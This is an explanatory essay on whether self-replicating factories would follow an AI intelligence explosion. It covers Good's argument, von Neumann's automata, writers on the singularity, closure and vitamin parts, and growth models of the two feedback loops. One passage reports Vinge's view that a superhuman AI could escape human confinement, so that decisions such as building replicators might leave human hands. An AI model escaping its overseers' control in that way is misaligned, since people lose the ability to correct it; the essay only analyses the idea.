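# Whether self-replicating machines would follow an intelligence explosion

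## The two ideas and the three questions about them

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. A self-replicating machine is a physical machine, or a set of factories and robots, that makes a working copy of itself from raw materials without human labour. Nobody has yet produced either, but the statistician I. J. Good set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, and a NASA study group sketched a self-replicating factory for the Moon in 1980.

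People commonly expect AI to surpass human intelligence first, and machines to multiply without human help after that. As stated, this expectation is hard to assess because it combines claims about dates, causes, and where one process stops and another starts.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than people do, and could design one better than itself. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would fall far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which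 one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*. The forecast was wrong, but Good's argument does not depend on when such a machine is built.

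Good's argument is weak where it claims that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Progress accelerates only if machines get better at research faster than the next improvement gets harder. Suppose that each generation does research twice as fast as the last, but each new step takes three times as much research. Every step then takes one and a half times as long as the one before, and progress slows even though the machines keep getting more intelligent. If each new step instead takes only one and a half times as much research, every step takes three quarters as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection against Good directly. In its models, an explosion may fail to follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of an input such as data,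 human labour or computing power.

Good's definition also covers only intellectual activities, and this gap matters more for the subject of factories. A machine that designs a better machine has produced a design, which somebody or something still has to build. There is little to build if the improvement is a better algorithm, but a great deal if it is a better chip.

### The loop and the singularity

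Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system improves AI and the improved AI does the next round of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues found that some authors apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, while others reserve it for full automation. Ord uses it broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that runs through AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing equipment together, so a single program doesn't have to rewrite its own code.

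In this wide sense the loop already exists. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that the share of its approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching that level. They define an explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter mathematical definition, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field literally expects that. The looser definition has the advantage that an observer could check whether it has been met.

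A software-only intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms on a fixed stock of computer chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) requires that progress accelerate even with no growth in computing power or in human researchers. Chan and colleagues single out this version because of its speed. A company can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

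The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change goes beyond human control or prediction, although authors disagree on what defines it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process, and the singularity as the end state. That scheme does not include factories. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, the computer scientist Stuart Russell disagreed, and TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) noted that there was no shared definition to settle the matter. An intelligence explosion is therefore a better reference point for dating events than the singularity.

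### Self-replicating machines and closure

"From raw materials" is the most important condition in the definition of a self-replicating machine. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of the 1980 study, illustrates this with a robot whose only task is to insert a fuse into another robot that is otherwise finished. Such a robot copies itself in a sense, but trivially, because someone else has done all the difficult work. The mathematician John von Neumann, the first to treat machine reproduction seriously, had already warned that the problem disappears if the parts are complex enough. It would be just as unhelpful to require a machine to create its copy out of nothing, which no animal can do either. The important factor is how much of the work between ore and finished copy the system does itself.

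Closure is the share of a replicating system's needs that the system itself supplies. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) divide it into matter (materials and parts), energy, and information (the ability to control the whole process).

A machine shop can have almost complete closure in parts but none in energy or control. One lathe can make only a few of its own parts, but a dozen different machine tools, including lathes, milling machines, drills and grinders, can make nearly all the parts of another dozen if someone delivers the metal. The shop's electricity comes from a power station that it did not build. Machinists must plan the cuts, load the metal, assemble the parts and correct mistakes.

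Closure in materials and energy becomes easier on a larger scale. Freitas and Merkle point out that the factories of the United States can, as a set, produce more factories, since otherwise there would be none. They accept such an economy as self-replicating even though people run it. It does not meet the definition above, because it needs human labour at every stage, but it does show that materials and energy pose no obstacle in principle. Their evidence on control is weaker. They cite computer viruses, which copy themselves without supervision, but a virus only has to get a file duplicated on a computer that already works, which is much simpler than running a smelter or finding out why a bearing has seized.

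Most designs have only partial closure. Freitas and Merkle report preliminary studies of manufacturing in space that put attainable closure at 90 to 96%, though for factories that did not have to copy themselves. Engineers call the missing 4 to 10% "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that a body needs and cannot make. These are typically microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. At 96% closure, a lunar project would have to ship only one twenty-fifth of the mass. But measuring closure by mass overstates how self-sufficient a factory is, because making a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment, and a factory without those chips has no control system.

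The NASA group asked three things of any design: whether the factory can make every kind of part, whether it can make enough of them, and whether it can make them fast enough. Speed matters because copies make further copies. The doubling time is how long a quantity, such as the stock of robots, takes to double. A factory that copies itself in one year, and whose copies do the same, has a doubling time of one year and becomes 1,024 factories after ten years. If 4% of each factory's mass comes from outside, the 512 new factories built in the tenth year would need vitamin parts with the mass of about twenty whole factories. An outside supplier that cannot double its own output every year would therefore limit how fast the factories multiply.

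In an industrial explosion, robots and factories build more and better robots and factories, so physical production grows faster and faster. Building more of the same machines would give production a constant doubling time, and building better ones would shorten it. The experience curve and energy payback time help to estimate how fast this could go. The experience curve is the observed fall in a product's cost as the total number ever made grows, so a robot that is expensive at first may become cheap after many millions have been made. Energy payback time is the time an energy source takes to produce the energy used to make it. A solar panel with a payback time of one year must run for a year to produce the energy for a second panel, even if the factory is highly advanced.

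### Copying software and making hardware

When people speak of AI systems that replicate themselves, they usually mean software that copies itself to another server. The copy runs on a chip that already exists, whereas a replicating factory adds to the stock of hardware. Researchers have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves this way, but those tests bear on security, not on how fast production can grow. Freitas and Merkle make the same distinction by limiting their book to "actual physical objects, not mere patterns of information".

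Copying software could still greatly expand the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems do research at expert level, with running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. More efficient software would let the same chips run more automated researchers, which is why *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares efficiency gains to population growth. Chan and colleagues estimate that, at full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply that workforce a hundredfold within months or years.

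Intellectual labour could thus increase greatly without any new factories. The additional researchers would still depend on a fixed supply of chips and electricity, and they could not do physical work such as pouring concrete.

### Three questions in place of one

The claim that self-replicating machines come after the singularity answers three questions: whether the machines arrive later, whether the intelligence explosion causes them, and whether they form a further stage or belong to the same process.

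The question of timing depends on two dates, and neither is precise. An intelligence explosion would have a beginning and, presumably, an end. Replication comes in degrees, so a factory with 96% closure might precede the explosion and one with full closure might follow it. Industrial growth could also speed up before any machine copies itself. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, expect an industrial explosion in three phases: AI first directs human workers, autonomous replicators come next, and manufacturing with atomic precision comes last.

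On the question of cause, a superhuman engineer might soon solve whatever keeps people from building a replicating factory. But Chan and colleagues warn that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and projects must comply with regulation. AI could also shorten the work by some years without being necessary to it, which would make it a weaker kind of cause than the usual story implies.

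The question of stages is partly one of definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes chip designs, manufacturing processes and robot bodies in what recursive self-improvement improves, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) allows that AI systems might improve by improving their physical hardware. By that definition, a chip factory that robots build and run is part of the loop. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops with different time lags, which is compatible with a single process whose parts start at different times. The answer also depends on what the replicating factories produce, because they feed the loop if they make chips and power plants for AI research but are a separate, parallel expansion if they make ships and houses.

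The three questions can have different answers. Suppose an intelligence explosion takes place, and ten years later a team of engineers switches on a replicating factory on the Moon, built with ordinary automation from plans older than the explosion. The machines would come after the explosion, but superhuman AI would have played no part in creating them. Freitas, who co-edited the NASA report, held that the automation technology of the time already made it feasible to design such a factory, with no superhuman AI in the plan. Nobody built it, and a feasible design is far from a working factory, so his view shows only that the two ideas are separable. The order could also be reversed. If an intelligence explosion stalled for lack of chips, and replicating factories then supplied them, the machines would come first and be among its causes.

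### Why the order matters

AI research uses computing power both for experiments and for running the AI systems that do the research. If those experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, then a software-driven explosion is not possible, based on the limited data that Chan and colleagues cite. They consider it unsettled whether experiments do need this. If they do, production of chips and the energy to run them would have to multiply before or during an intelligence explosion, rather than only after it. In fields such as biology, progress may also depend on slow and expensive feedback from the real world, however much software improves.

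The order also affects who holds power, and for how long. Chan and colleagues think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, where software is enough. Building tanks, ships and power stations also takes factories. Davidson and MacAskill raise the possibility that an authoritarian state might lose the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and still win industrial dominance. If replicating factories followed within months, a lead in AI would probably become a lead in production. A gap of ten or twenty years would give a rival with more robots, mines and building sites time to catch up.

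Defence against new dangers faces the same delay. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, as Chan and colleagues note, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, deliver and administer each dose of vaccine.

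## How writers on the singularity place self-replicating machines

The writers who defined the technological singularity were thinking mainly about minds, and few of them said outright where self-replicating machines belong, so a reader has to infer it from their definitions. One way is to apply each definition to two imagined worlds. In the first, AI far surpasses people at every intellectual task, but every factory still depends on human labour. In the second, factories copy themselves across deserts or the surface of the Moon, but no machine thinks better than a person does. If only the first world meets an author's definition of a singularity, that author does not count replication as part of it.

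Some authors leave replication out of their accounts of the singularity, while others treat it as a separate technology that might well come first. Others describe it as a step within the loop of self-improvement or a stage that follows it. Several authors give more than one of these answers, depending on which of their definitions one uses.

### Von Neumann's two ideas

John von Neumann developed a theory of machine reproduction, and later writers trace the word "singularity" in this sense to him. There is little evidence that he connected the two.

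In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article, the mathematician Ulam (1958), who had known von Neumann for 25 years, recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live in familiar ways. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in a single sentence and gave neither its date nor the technology the speakers had in mind. He placed it among recollections of von Neumann's conversation, just after a worry that humanity might one day lose interest in abstract science. Elsewhere, the article mentions automata several times as a branch of mathematics. Ulam reported that von Neumann expected nuclear energy to change society more than any other technology.

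The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted von Neumann's remark in *Technological Singularity* and thought it referred to ordinary progress rather than the creation of superhuman intellect. Taken at face value, the remark would cover both imagined worlds, since either might end human affairs as we know them.

Von Neumann came closer to connecting the ideas in lectures of December 1949, which appear in his *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He imagined an automaton floating in a large container with an unlimited supply of simple parts, which it picks up and joins together. An automaton that builds something must hold a full description of the product as well as the rules for building it, so it should be more complicated than the product, as a machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes. Machines that build machines should therefore have ever simpler offspring, yet living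 things have descended from far simpler ancestors.

Von Neumann proposed that there is a critical size below which automata can build only automata simpler than themselves. Above it the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others that are more complex and capable than itself. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but conceded that he had neither a good estimate nor a proper definition of complexity.

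*From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early designs, explains how von Neumann's self-replicating machine would copy itself. A building unit reads a tape and builds whatever machine the tape describes. A copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a control unit coordinates the other two. If the tape describes the whole machine, they produce a second machine with its own tape. Any change to the tape passes to the offspring, so a machine can have descendants that do harder tasks than it can. Von Neumann designed it this way because he wanted machines that could solve difficult scientific and engineering problems, and he saw reproduction and evolution as a way to get them.

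Von Neumann's account looks much like the intelligence explosion Good described sixteen years later, since both suppose a threshold above which each generation of machines builds a better one. But Good's machine improves its successor because it understands machine design, while von Neumann's relies on changes to an inherited tape, which require no understanding and may well make the offspring worse. Von Neumann also reverses the popular order, with reproduction coming first and leading to highly capable machines. His floating automaton starts from finished parts, so it has no closure in materials. He admitted that by assuming the parts he had left out half of the problem, perhaps the more important half.

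### Definitions that require only a superior mind

Vinge treats superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He described several ways of reaching it, including computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Three of these depend on better hardware, but none requires machines that reproduce. The singularity, as he describes it, would therefore have happened once superhuman AI existed, even if factories were still ordinary.

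Vinge was nearly explicit about the opposite case, a world without superhuman intelligence. He wrote that we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He suggested that computer hardware might stop improving because people could not automate the design work that further improvement required. The result would look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Self-replicating factories would fit this picture, since they would make existing goods abundant without increasing the supply of new designs.

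Vinge may have been too quick to dismiss the riches. In the same article he repeated a remark by Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), that governments with such technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. That would end human affairs as we know them about as thoroughly as a superhuman mind could, and it would require only production without workers. Vinge defined the singularity by the cause he found most important, which leaves out other changes of that size.

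In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three senses of the word. In a loose sense, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it means a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He considered the core sense to be an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Replicating factories might by themselves produce a singularity in the loose sense, but not in the core sense.

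His argument for a singularity in the core sense has three premises:

- There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
- This will soon lead to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- That AI will soon lead to superintelligence, which he puts at least as far above the best human mind as that mind is above a mouse's.

Each premise of David Chalmers's argument for a singularity holds only "absent defeaters". He defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention.

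Manufacturing does not appear in any of the premises, but it could matter greatly to the last one. Suppose a superhuman AI has a design for its successor but no chips to run it on. If the shortage counts as a defeater, the argument still stands, but its conclusion is weaker. If a system without chips instead lacks the capacity to create its successor, the premise is false until somebody makes the chips. Chalmers considered software the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI, but that judgement was about reaching human level and leaves open what limits progress above it.

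He uses "soon" to mean within decades, which is long enough for ordinary industry to build many chip factories, and perhaps for self-replicating ones to appear. So an industrial expansion could easily happen during a singularity in his core sense, even though his definition doesn't require one.

In an essay that first appeared on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky divided thinking about the singularity into three schools. One, which he called the Event Horizon and associated with Vinge as its advocate, holds that superhuman minds make the future unpredictable. The strong form of this view is that nobody can know what a superhuman intelligence would do without being at least that intelligent. If that is right, people who expect replicating machines to come next cannot know that such an intelligence would build them.

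Vinge expected that developments people had thought were a million years away would probably happen within the next century, so he did not keep to the strong form of the claim, that nothing after the singularity can be predicted. But anyone who does accept the strong form cannot consistently predict that self-replicating machines will follow the singularity.

### Replication as a separate technology

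Another of Yudkowsky's schools, Accelerating Change, holds that technological change in general feeds on itself and therefore speeds up. In the strong version, the change follows smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when a new technology will arrive. Yudkowsky's leading example of an advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) gives the accelerating pace of human-made technology as the key idea behind the singularity. On this view, the same acceleration produces both AI and replicating factories, and either could come first, depending on their respective curves.

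Drexler, in *Engines of Creation*, gave the best-known account of replication as a technology in its own right. His assemblers are molecular machines that would build objects, including more assemblers, by putting molecules in place. Their feasibility is an engineering question, and he defined them without reference to superhuman intelligence. Drexler also wrote about automated design, and Vinge counted him among those who expected superhuman intelligence in the near future.

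Automated engineers might design the first assembler, and assemblers might make the computers that run better automated engineers. If assemblers came first, something like the world of copying factories would exist before superhuman AI, and Vinge's singularity would still lie ahead. If AI came first, assemblers might be among its early products.

Whether superhuman AI would lead to self-replicating machines depends on who controls the AI as well as on what it can invent, and Drexler and Vinge disagreed about control. According to Vinge, Drexler thought that people could confine superhuman systems, examine their results and use them safely. People would then decide whether to build a replicator that the AI had designed. Vinge considered confinement impractical, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would find a way out over what it experienced as years. If Vinge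 was right, the decision to build a replicator might not rest with people.

Living cells copied themselves for a very long time before anything could think, and Kurzweil's own sequence of epochs puts biology and DNA before brains. This shows that a replicator need not understand how it works. The precedent is limited, though, because evolution took an immense time to produce the cell, and engineers would have to design a self-replicating factory.

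### Hardware inside the loop of self-improvement

Some accounts of self-improvement include the hardware the AI runs on, which makes physical production part of the process. The clearest early case is what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, in which an AI designs a faster processor, runs on it, and so designs the next one sooner. Chalmers credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985, and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996.

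In that version, processor speed doubles with every two years of work, as the AI experiences time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AI then works twice as fast, so the second takes one year, and the following doublings take six months, three months and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point speed would have passed every finite limit. Chalmers points out that the laws of physics would stop the process somewhere, though perhaps far above the human level. He also says that the speed and intelligence explosions are logically independent, since minds could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse.

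The halving works only if every step in the two years speeds up with the AI. Design might, but a faster designer does not by itself make a factory produce processors faster. Suppose the two years are all design, and manufacturing adds a fixed three months to every round. Ten doublings then take about six and a half years instead of four, and no doubling can take less than three months. If manufacturing adds a fixed two years, ten doublings take about 24 years. Growth can still be rapid in these cases, but it no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, because manufacturing limits how fast each doubling can happen.

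To sustain a speed explosion, factories would have to switch to new chip designs and produce them ever more quickly. Self-replication alone would not let them do this. It would multiply the number of chips the world can make, but a thousand copies of a slow factory take as long as one to deliver the first chip of a new design. More chips could still speed up research in a different way, by letting more AI systems work at once.

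Vinge also doubted how much speed alone would achieve. He called a mind that is merely very fast "weakly superhuman", and wondered whether a thousand years of living at high speed would give a dog any human insight. By that standard, faster hardware, or more of it, would produce only weakly superhuman minds.

Yudkowsky assigned Good and himself to the third of his schools, the Intelligence Explosion. In its strong form, each improvement in intelligence triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. His main example is people using brain-computer interfaces to design better ones, a process that does not require replicating factories.

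Yudkowsky objected to forecasters who extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, as far as 2099. He expected faster progress once smarter-than-human minds and nanotechnology let it proceed at the speed of transistors. In this argument, manufacturing, in the form of nanotechnology, is a means by which minds keep improving. An AI that built molecular factories to get more computing power would be replicating machinery as a step in its own improvement.

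In the chain-reaction picture, whether an intelligence explosion needs self-replicating machines seems to depend on how many further improvements each software improvement triggers. If software improvements alone trigger more than one successor each, the explosion can run without such machines. If they trigger slightly fewer than one, it dies out unless new hardware makes up the difference. Factories that copy themselves without improving their design do not start the chain at all.

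In the epilogue of his book, Kurzweil also described an intelligence that runs on enormously powerful computers and improves its own design, "both hardware and software", in a rapidly accelerating cycle.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion by what AI has to improve. In a software-only explosion, AI improves only software. An AI-technology explosion also requires it to improve chip technology, and a full-stack explosion requires it to improve chip production as well. They expect automation to reach chip production last, with the longest delays, because companies have to build new chip factories.

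Even a full-stack intelligence explosion need not involve self-replication, since AI could improve chip production for some time by directing human workers. Replicating factories would be one way to carry the explosion further. Where they fit in this scheme therefore depends partly on how powerful the software feedback loop turns out to be.

### Replication as a later stage

Kurzweil's account is the closest to the popular expectation that superhuman AI will come first and self-replicating machines afterwards. His fifth epoch is the merger of human technology with human intelligence, and his sixth is titled "The Universe Wakes Up". In a video for Big Think, he described the sixth epoch as the time "when we go out into the rest of the universe". His *Epilogue* estimates that the universe could support about 10^90 calculations per second, roughly 10^60 times the power of all the human brains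 on Earth when he wrote.

Nobody could launch enough hardware from Earth for Kurzweil's sixth epoch, so the machines would presumably have to build more machines from whatever matter they found. Kurzweil therefore takes self-replication for granted on an enormous scale. Without it, the merger of the fifth epoch could still happen, but the expansion into space would stall. Factories that could copy themselves but had no minds might spread from planet to planet, but they would not make the universe "wake up" as Kurzweil describes.

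Kurzweil does, however, place some advanced manufacturing before the end. In the same video he says that the fifth epoch requires both intelligence equal to ours and the nanotechnology to put it inside our bodies and brains. That nanotechnology therefore has to mature before or during the merger. This doesn't imply a need for self-replication, because ordinary factories might conceivably make the devices.

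Vinge also placed expansion into space after the singularity, though only in passing. He noted that science-fiction writers could once treat galactic empires as belonging to the posthuman era, but now had to place even interplanetary empires there.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) distinguish an intelligence explosion, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion, and give reasons to expect them in that order. They argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would speed up AI research and then technology in general, until a century's worth of progress took less than ten years. They think explosive industrial expansion would probably follow. Their case rests on the supply of research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year worldwide. They estimate that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive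 labour. Once the AI share rivals the human share, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

In this scheme, inventing self-replicating machines would be part of the technology explosion, and running them would drive the industrial explosion. With these categories, one can also describe the two imagined worlds without deciding which deserves to be called a singularity. A world with superhuman AI and human-run factories would have the intelligence explosion and perhaps much of the technology explosion. A world with self-replicating factories but no superhuman AI would have fast industrial growth without the other two explosions.

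The technology explosion and the industrial explosion are less distinct than their names suggest. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate their claim by compressing the century after 1925 into a decade, in which the Manhattan Project takes three months from its launch to the bombing of Hiroshima. Much of that project was building plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and better physicists alone would not have finished them in three months. Their list of the century's technologies also includes national electricity grids, which are mostly construction. Progress of this kind can speed up tenfold only if construction speeds up too. They do expect a greater speed-up in mathematics and computer science than in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. For heavy engineering, the industrial explosion might have to start before the technology explosion could go very far.

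"A step beyond the singularity" does not appear to be an established term. Kurzweil's sixth epoch is the nearest idea to it, and the industrial explosion is the closest counterpart in recent work. When Yudkowsky rejected an older definition of the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, he argued that a thesis needs premises and a conclusion as well as a definition. By that standard, the phrase still needs a premise that explains why self-replicating machines would have to come after superhuman AI.

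MacAskill and Moorhouse come close to giving a reason to expect self-replicating machines to follow an intelligence explosion. They treat research effort as the main limit on progress, and AI would supply much more of it. This makes earlier replication less likely but still possible, since a large enough human programme could also overcome a lack of engineering effort. If the obstacle is instead the cost of machinery or the supply of materials, more researchers may not remove it quickly.

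### The claim that the singularity has arrived

When Sam Altman announced in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, factories still ran on human labour and none could copy itself. Anyone who accepts his announcement must therefore be using a definition of the singularity that does not include self-replication.

Some of the definitions that leave out replication are still hard to satisfy. Vinge's requires a greater-than-human intelligence to be driving progress. Chalmers's core sense requires Good's loop to have run away, and Chan and colleagues judged in the same year that AI's productivity gains were not yet large enough for that. The announcement is easiest to defend in the loose sense, as a claim about rapid technological change whose consequences nobody can foresee. But replicating factories would be more change of the same kind, so in that sense they would be part of the singularity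 rather than something beyond it.

The announcement also treats the singularity as a period people can live through while factories and offices keep operating. Von Neumann, as Ulam reported, spoke of a point beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. If the singularity is instead a period that has already started and may last for decades, self-replicating machines could arrive during it, and "after the singularity" would not give a date for their arrival until someone specified how the period ends.

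## What growth models say about the two feedback loops

A growth model turns a loose claim, such as "AI will improve itself", into an equation whose consequences anyone can check. Researchers can use it to work out which conditions would lead to slow growth and which to runaway growth, but they need measurements to tell whether those conditions hold. Similar equations describe machines that build machines and AI systems that improve AI, with one main difference. The number of machines grows exponentially if they just keep copying themselves, whereas AI research also has to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

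### Machines that build machines

If each machine builds c new ones per year, a stock of N machines grows at the rate dN/dt = c·N. This growth is exponential, so a starting stock of N₀ machines reaches N₀·e^(ct) after t years. The doubling time stays at (ln 2)/c, or about 0.69/c, years for as long as materials, energy and space last, even if nobody improves the design.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) applies the same reasoning to a whole economy in which machines can replace workers at every task. If each machine can build A machines per year, the economy invests a share s of its output in new machines, and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at the rate s·A − d. If A were one, all output went into new machines, and none wore out, the stock would double in about eight months. If half of the output went to consumers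 and a tenth of the machines wore out each year, doubling would take about 21 months.

Now suppose that machines become easier to build as their number grows, so that the labour needed to build each one falls in proportion to N^(−b). The same stock can then build N^b times as many, and the equation becomes dN/dt = c·N^(1+b). The growth rate, c·N^b, rises with the stock, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

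Integrating this equation gives N₀^(−b) − N^(−b) = b·c·t. As N grows without limit, N^(−b) shrinks to zero, so the left side approaches N₀^(−b). The stock in the model therefore becomes infinite at a finite time, 1/(b·g), where g = c·N₀^b is the starting growth rate.

As an example, suppose the growth rate doubles after every k doublings of the stock, so b = 1/k, and the stock starts at a growth rate that would double it in one year, so g = ln 2. The blow-up then comes after k/ln 2 years. The table also shows when the doubling time would reach one week.

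| Doublings of the stock for each doubling of the growth rate (k) | Fall in labour per machine at each doubling of the stock | Years until blow-up | Years until the doubling time is one week | Stock at that point, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 52 |
| 3 | 21% | 4.3 | 4.2 | about 140,000 |
| 5 | 13% | 7.2 | 7.1 | about 380 million |

With k = 3, most of the time passes while the stock is still small. The first ten doublings take 3.9 years, and the next seven take about four months. Without learning, one factory would grow to only 19 in 4.2 years, instead of about 140,000.

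No physical process can become infinite, so something has to stop the doubling time from shrinking. If the doubling time cannot fall below one week, growth becomes exponential again once it reaches that limit, but the stock still grows a thousandfold every ten weeks. At that pace, a shortage of materials or energy would probably end the expansion soon afterwards.

The example assumes that learning continues at the same rate through seventeen doublings. A realistic value for b would have to come from measured experience curves. The example also assumes that learning saves time as well as labour, but a robot crew that learned to build a factory with half the work might still have to wait just as long for the concrete to harden.

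Machines could also improve through deliberate research. Trammell and Korinek point out that once labour no longer limits production, it becomes worthwhile to develop technology that makes machines better at building machines. If A rises steadily as a result, the growth rate grows exponentially. The number of robots might double in one year and triple in the next. This is faster than exponential growth, but the number remains finite at every date.

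### AI systems that improve AI

In the research loop, even exponential growth depends on a condition. Ord starts from a standard equation for the growth of ideas, dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β), where A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most one because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above zero if ideas become harder to find.

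Once AI systems do all the research, research labour, L, equals computing power, C, multiplied by software efficiency, A. The growth equation then becomes dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β). With a fixed stock of chips, software efficiency grows faster than exponentially if λ is greater than β, exponentially if they are equal, and slower than exponentially if λ is smaller.

The difference λ − β therefore plays the same role in this loop as b does in the machine loop. But b is zero for machines that learn nothing, which leaves them with exponential growth, whereas λ − β can easily be negative. Copying a robot factory does not make it harder to copy again, at least until resources run short, but each software improvement has to be a new discovery.

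Economists usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which must exceed one for progress to accelerate. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for the whole economy. At that value, automating research alone would raise the long-run rate of technological growth only from a third to a half of the population growth rate, although a burst of faster progress could come first. For semiconductors, historical data suggest a ratio of about five, if the industry benefited little from advances elsewhere.

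For AI software, Davidson and colleagues cite a central estimate of 1.2 for the ratio, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The software loop would fizzle out at the low end of that range and accelerate strongly at the high end. These figures also come from research done by humans, so the ratio may differ for AI. Trammell and Korinek note that developers could copy the best AI researcher, while a growing human profession has to recruit less able people. But if experiments have to be run in sequence, adding researchers eventually stops helping.

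The assumption that L = C·A is also questionable, because it treats more copies of an AI researcher as equivalent to a better one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that, under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's early GPT models. The paper therefore models capability separately, as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform.

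Ord agrees that the standard equation describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, but thinks it may be a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent. That seems right once AI can do every part of the research. Before then, the objection is stronger, because extra copies of an AI cannot do tasks that no copy can do.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the condition as a ratio between the strength of the feedback and the rate at which research becomes harder. When the ratio is below one, each round of improvement contributes less to the next. The threshold does not correspond to any particular level of capability, and several companies that share improvements can cross it together even if none would alone. The ratio can fall back below one as research becomes harder.

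### The time it takes to go around the loop

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but each AI system must exist before it can help design the next. Ord calls the time it takes to go around the loop once the "generation time". If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of trips fit into any finite period. Each trip adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite by any date, however large the gains.

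A growth model reaches infinity in finite time only if its generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to stay finite. They do in Solomonoff's speed explosion, where each doubling takes half as long as the last. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so a model with those times never reaches infinity in finite time, no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

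Suppose that every generation doubles capability, the first takes twelve months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Mathematically, capability becomes infinite after two years. If no generation can take less than one month, capability after two years is only 32 times its starting level, but it keeps doubling every month.

In Ord's models, growth can keep accelerating with a fixed generation time if each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last. Similarly, a factory might always need a month to make a copy but learn to make two copies at once, then four, then eight. The doubling time would keep falling, although the stock would never become infinite. The one-week floor on doubling time in the earlier example is therefore a stronger restriction than a minimum time for making one copy.

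Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Redesigning the software tools around an AI model may take seconds, but designing better training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably stop producing gains if the rest stayed the same.

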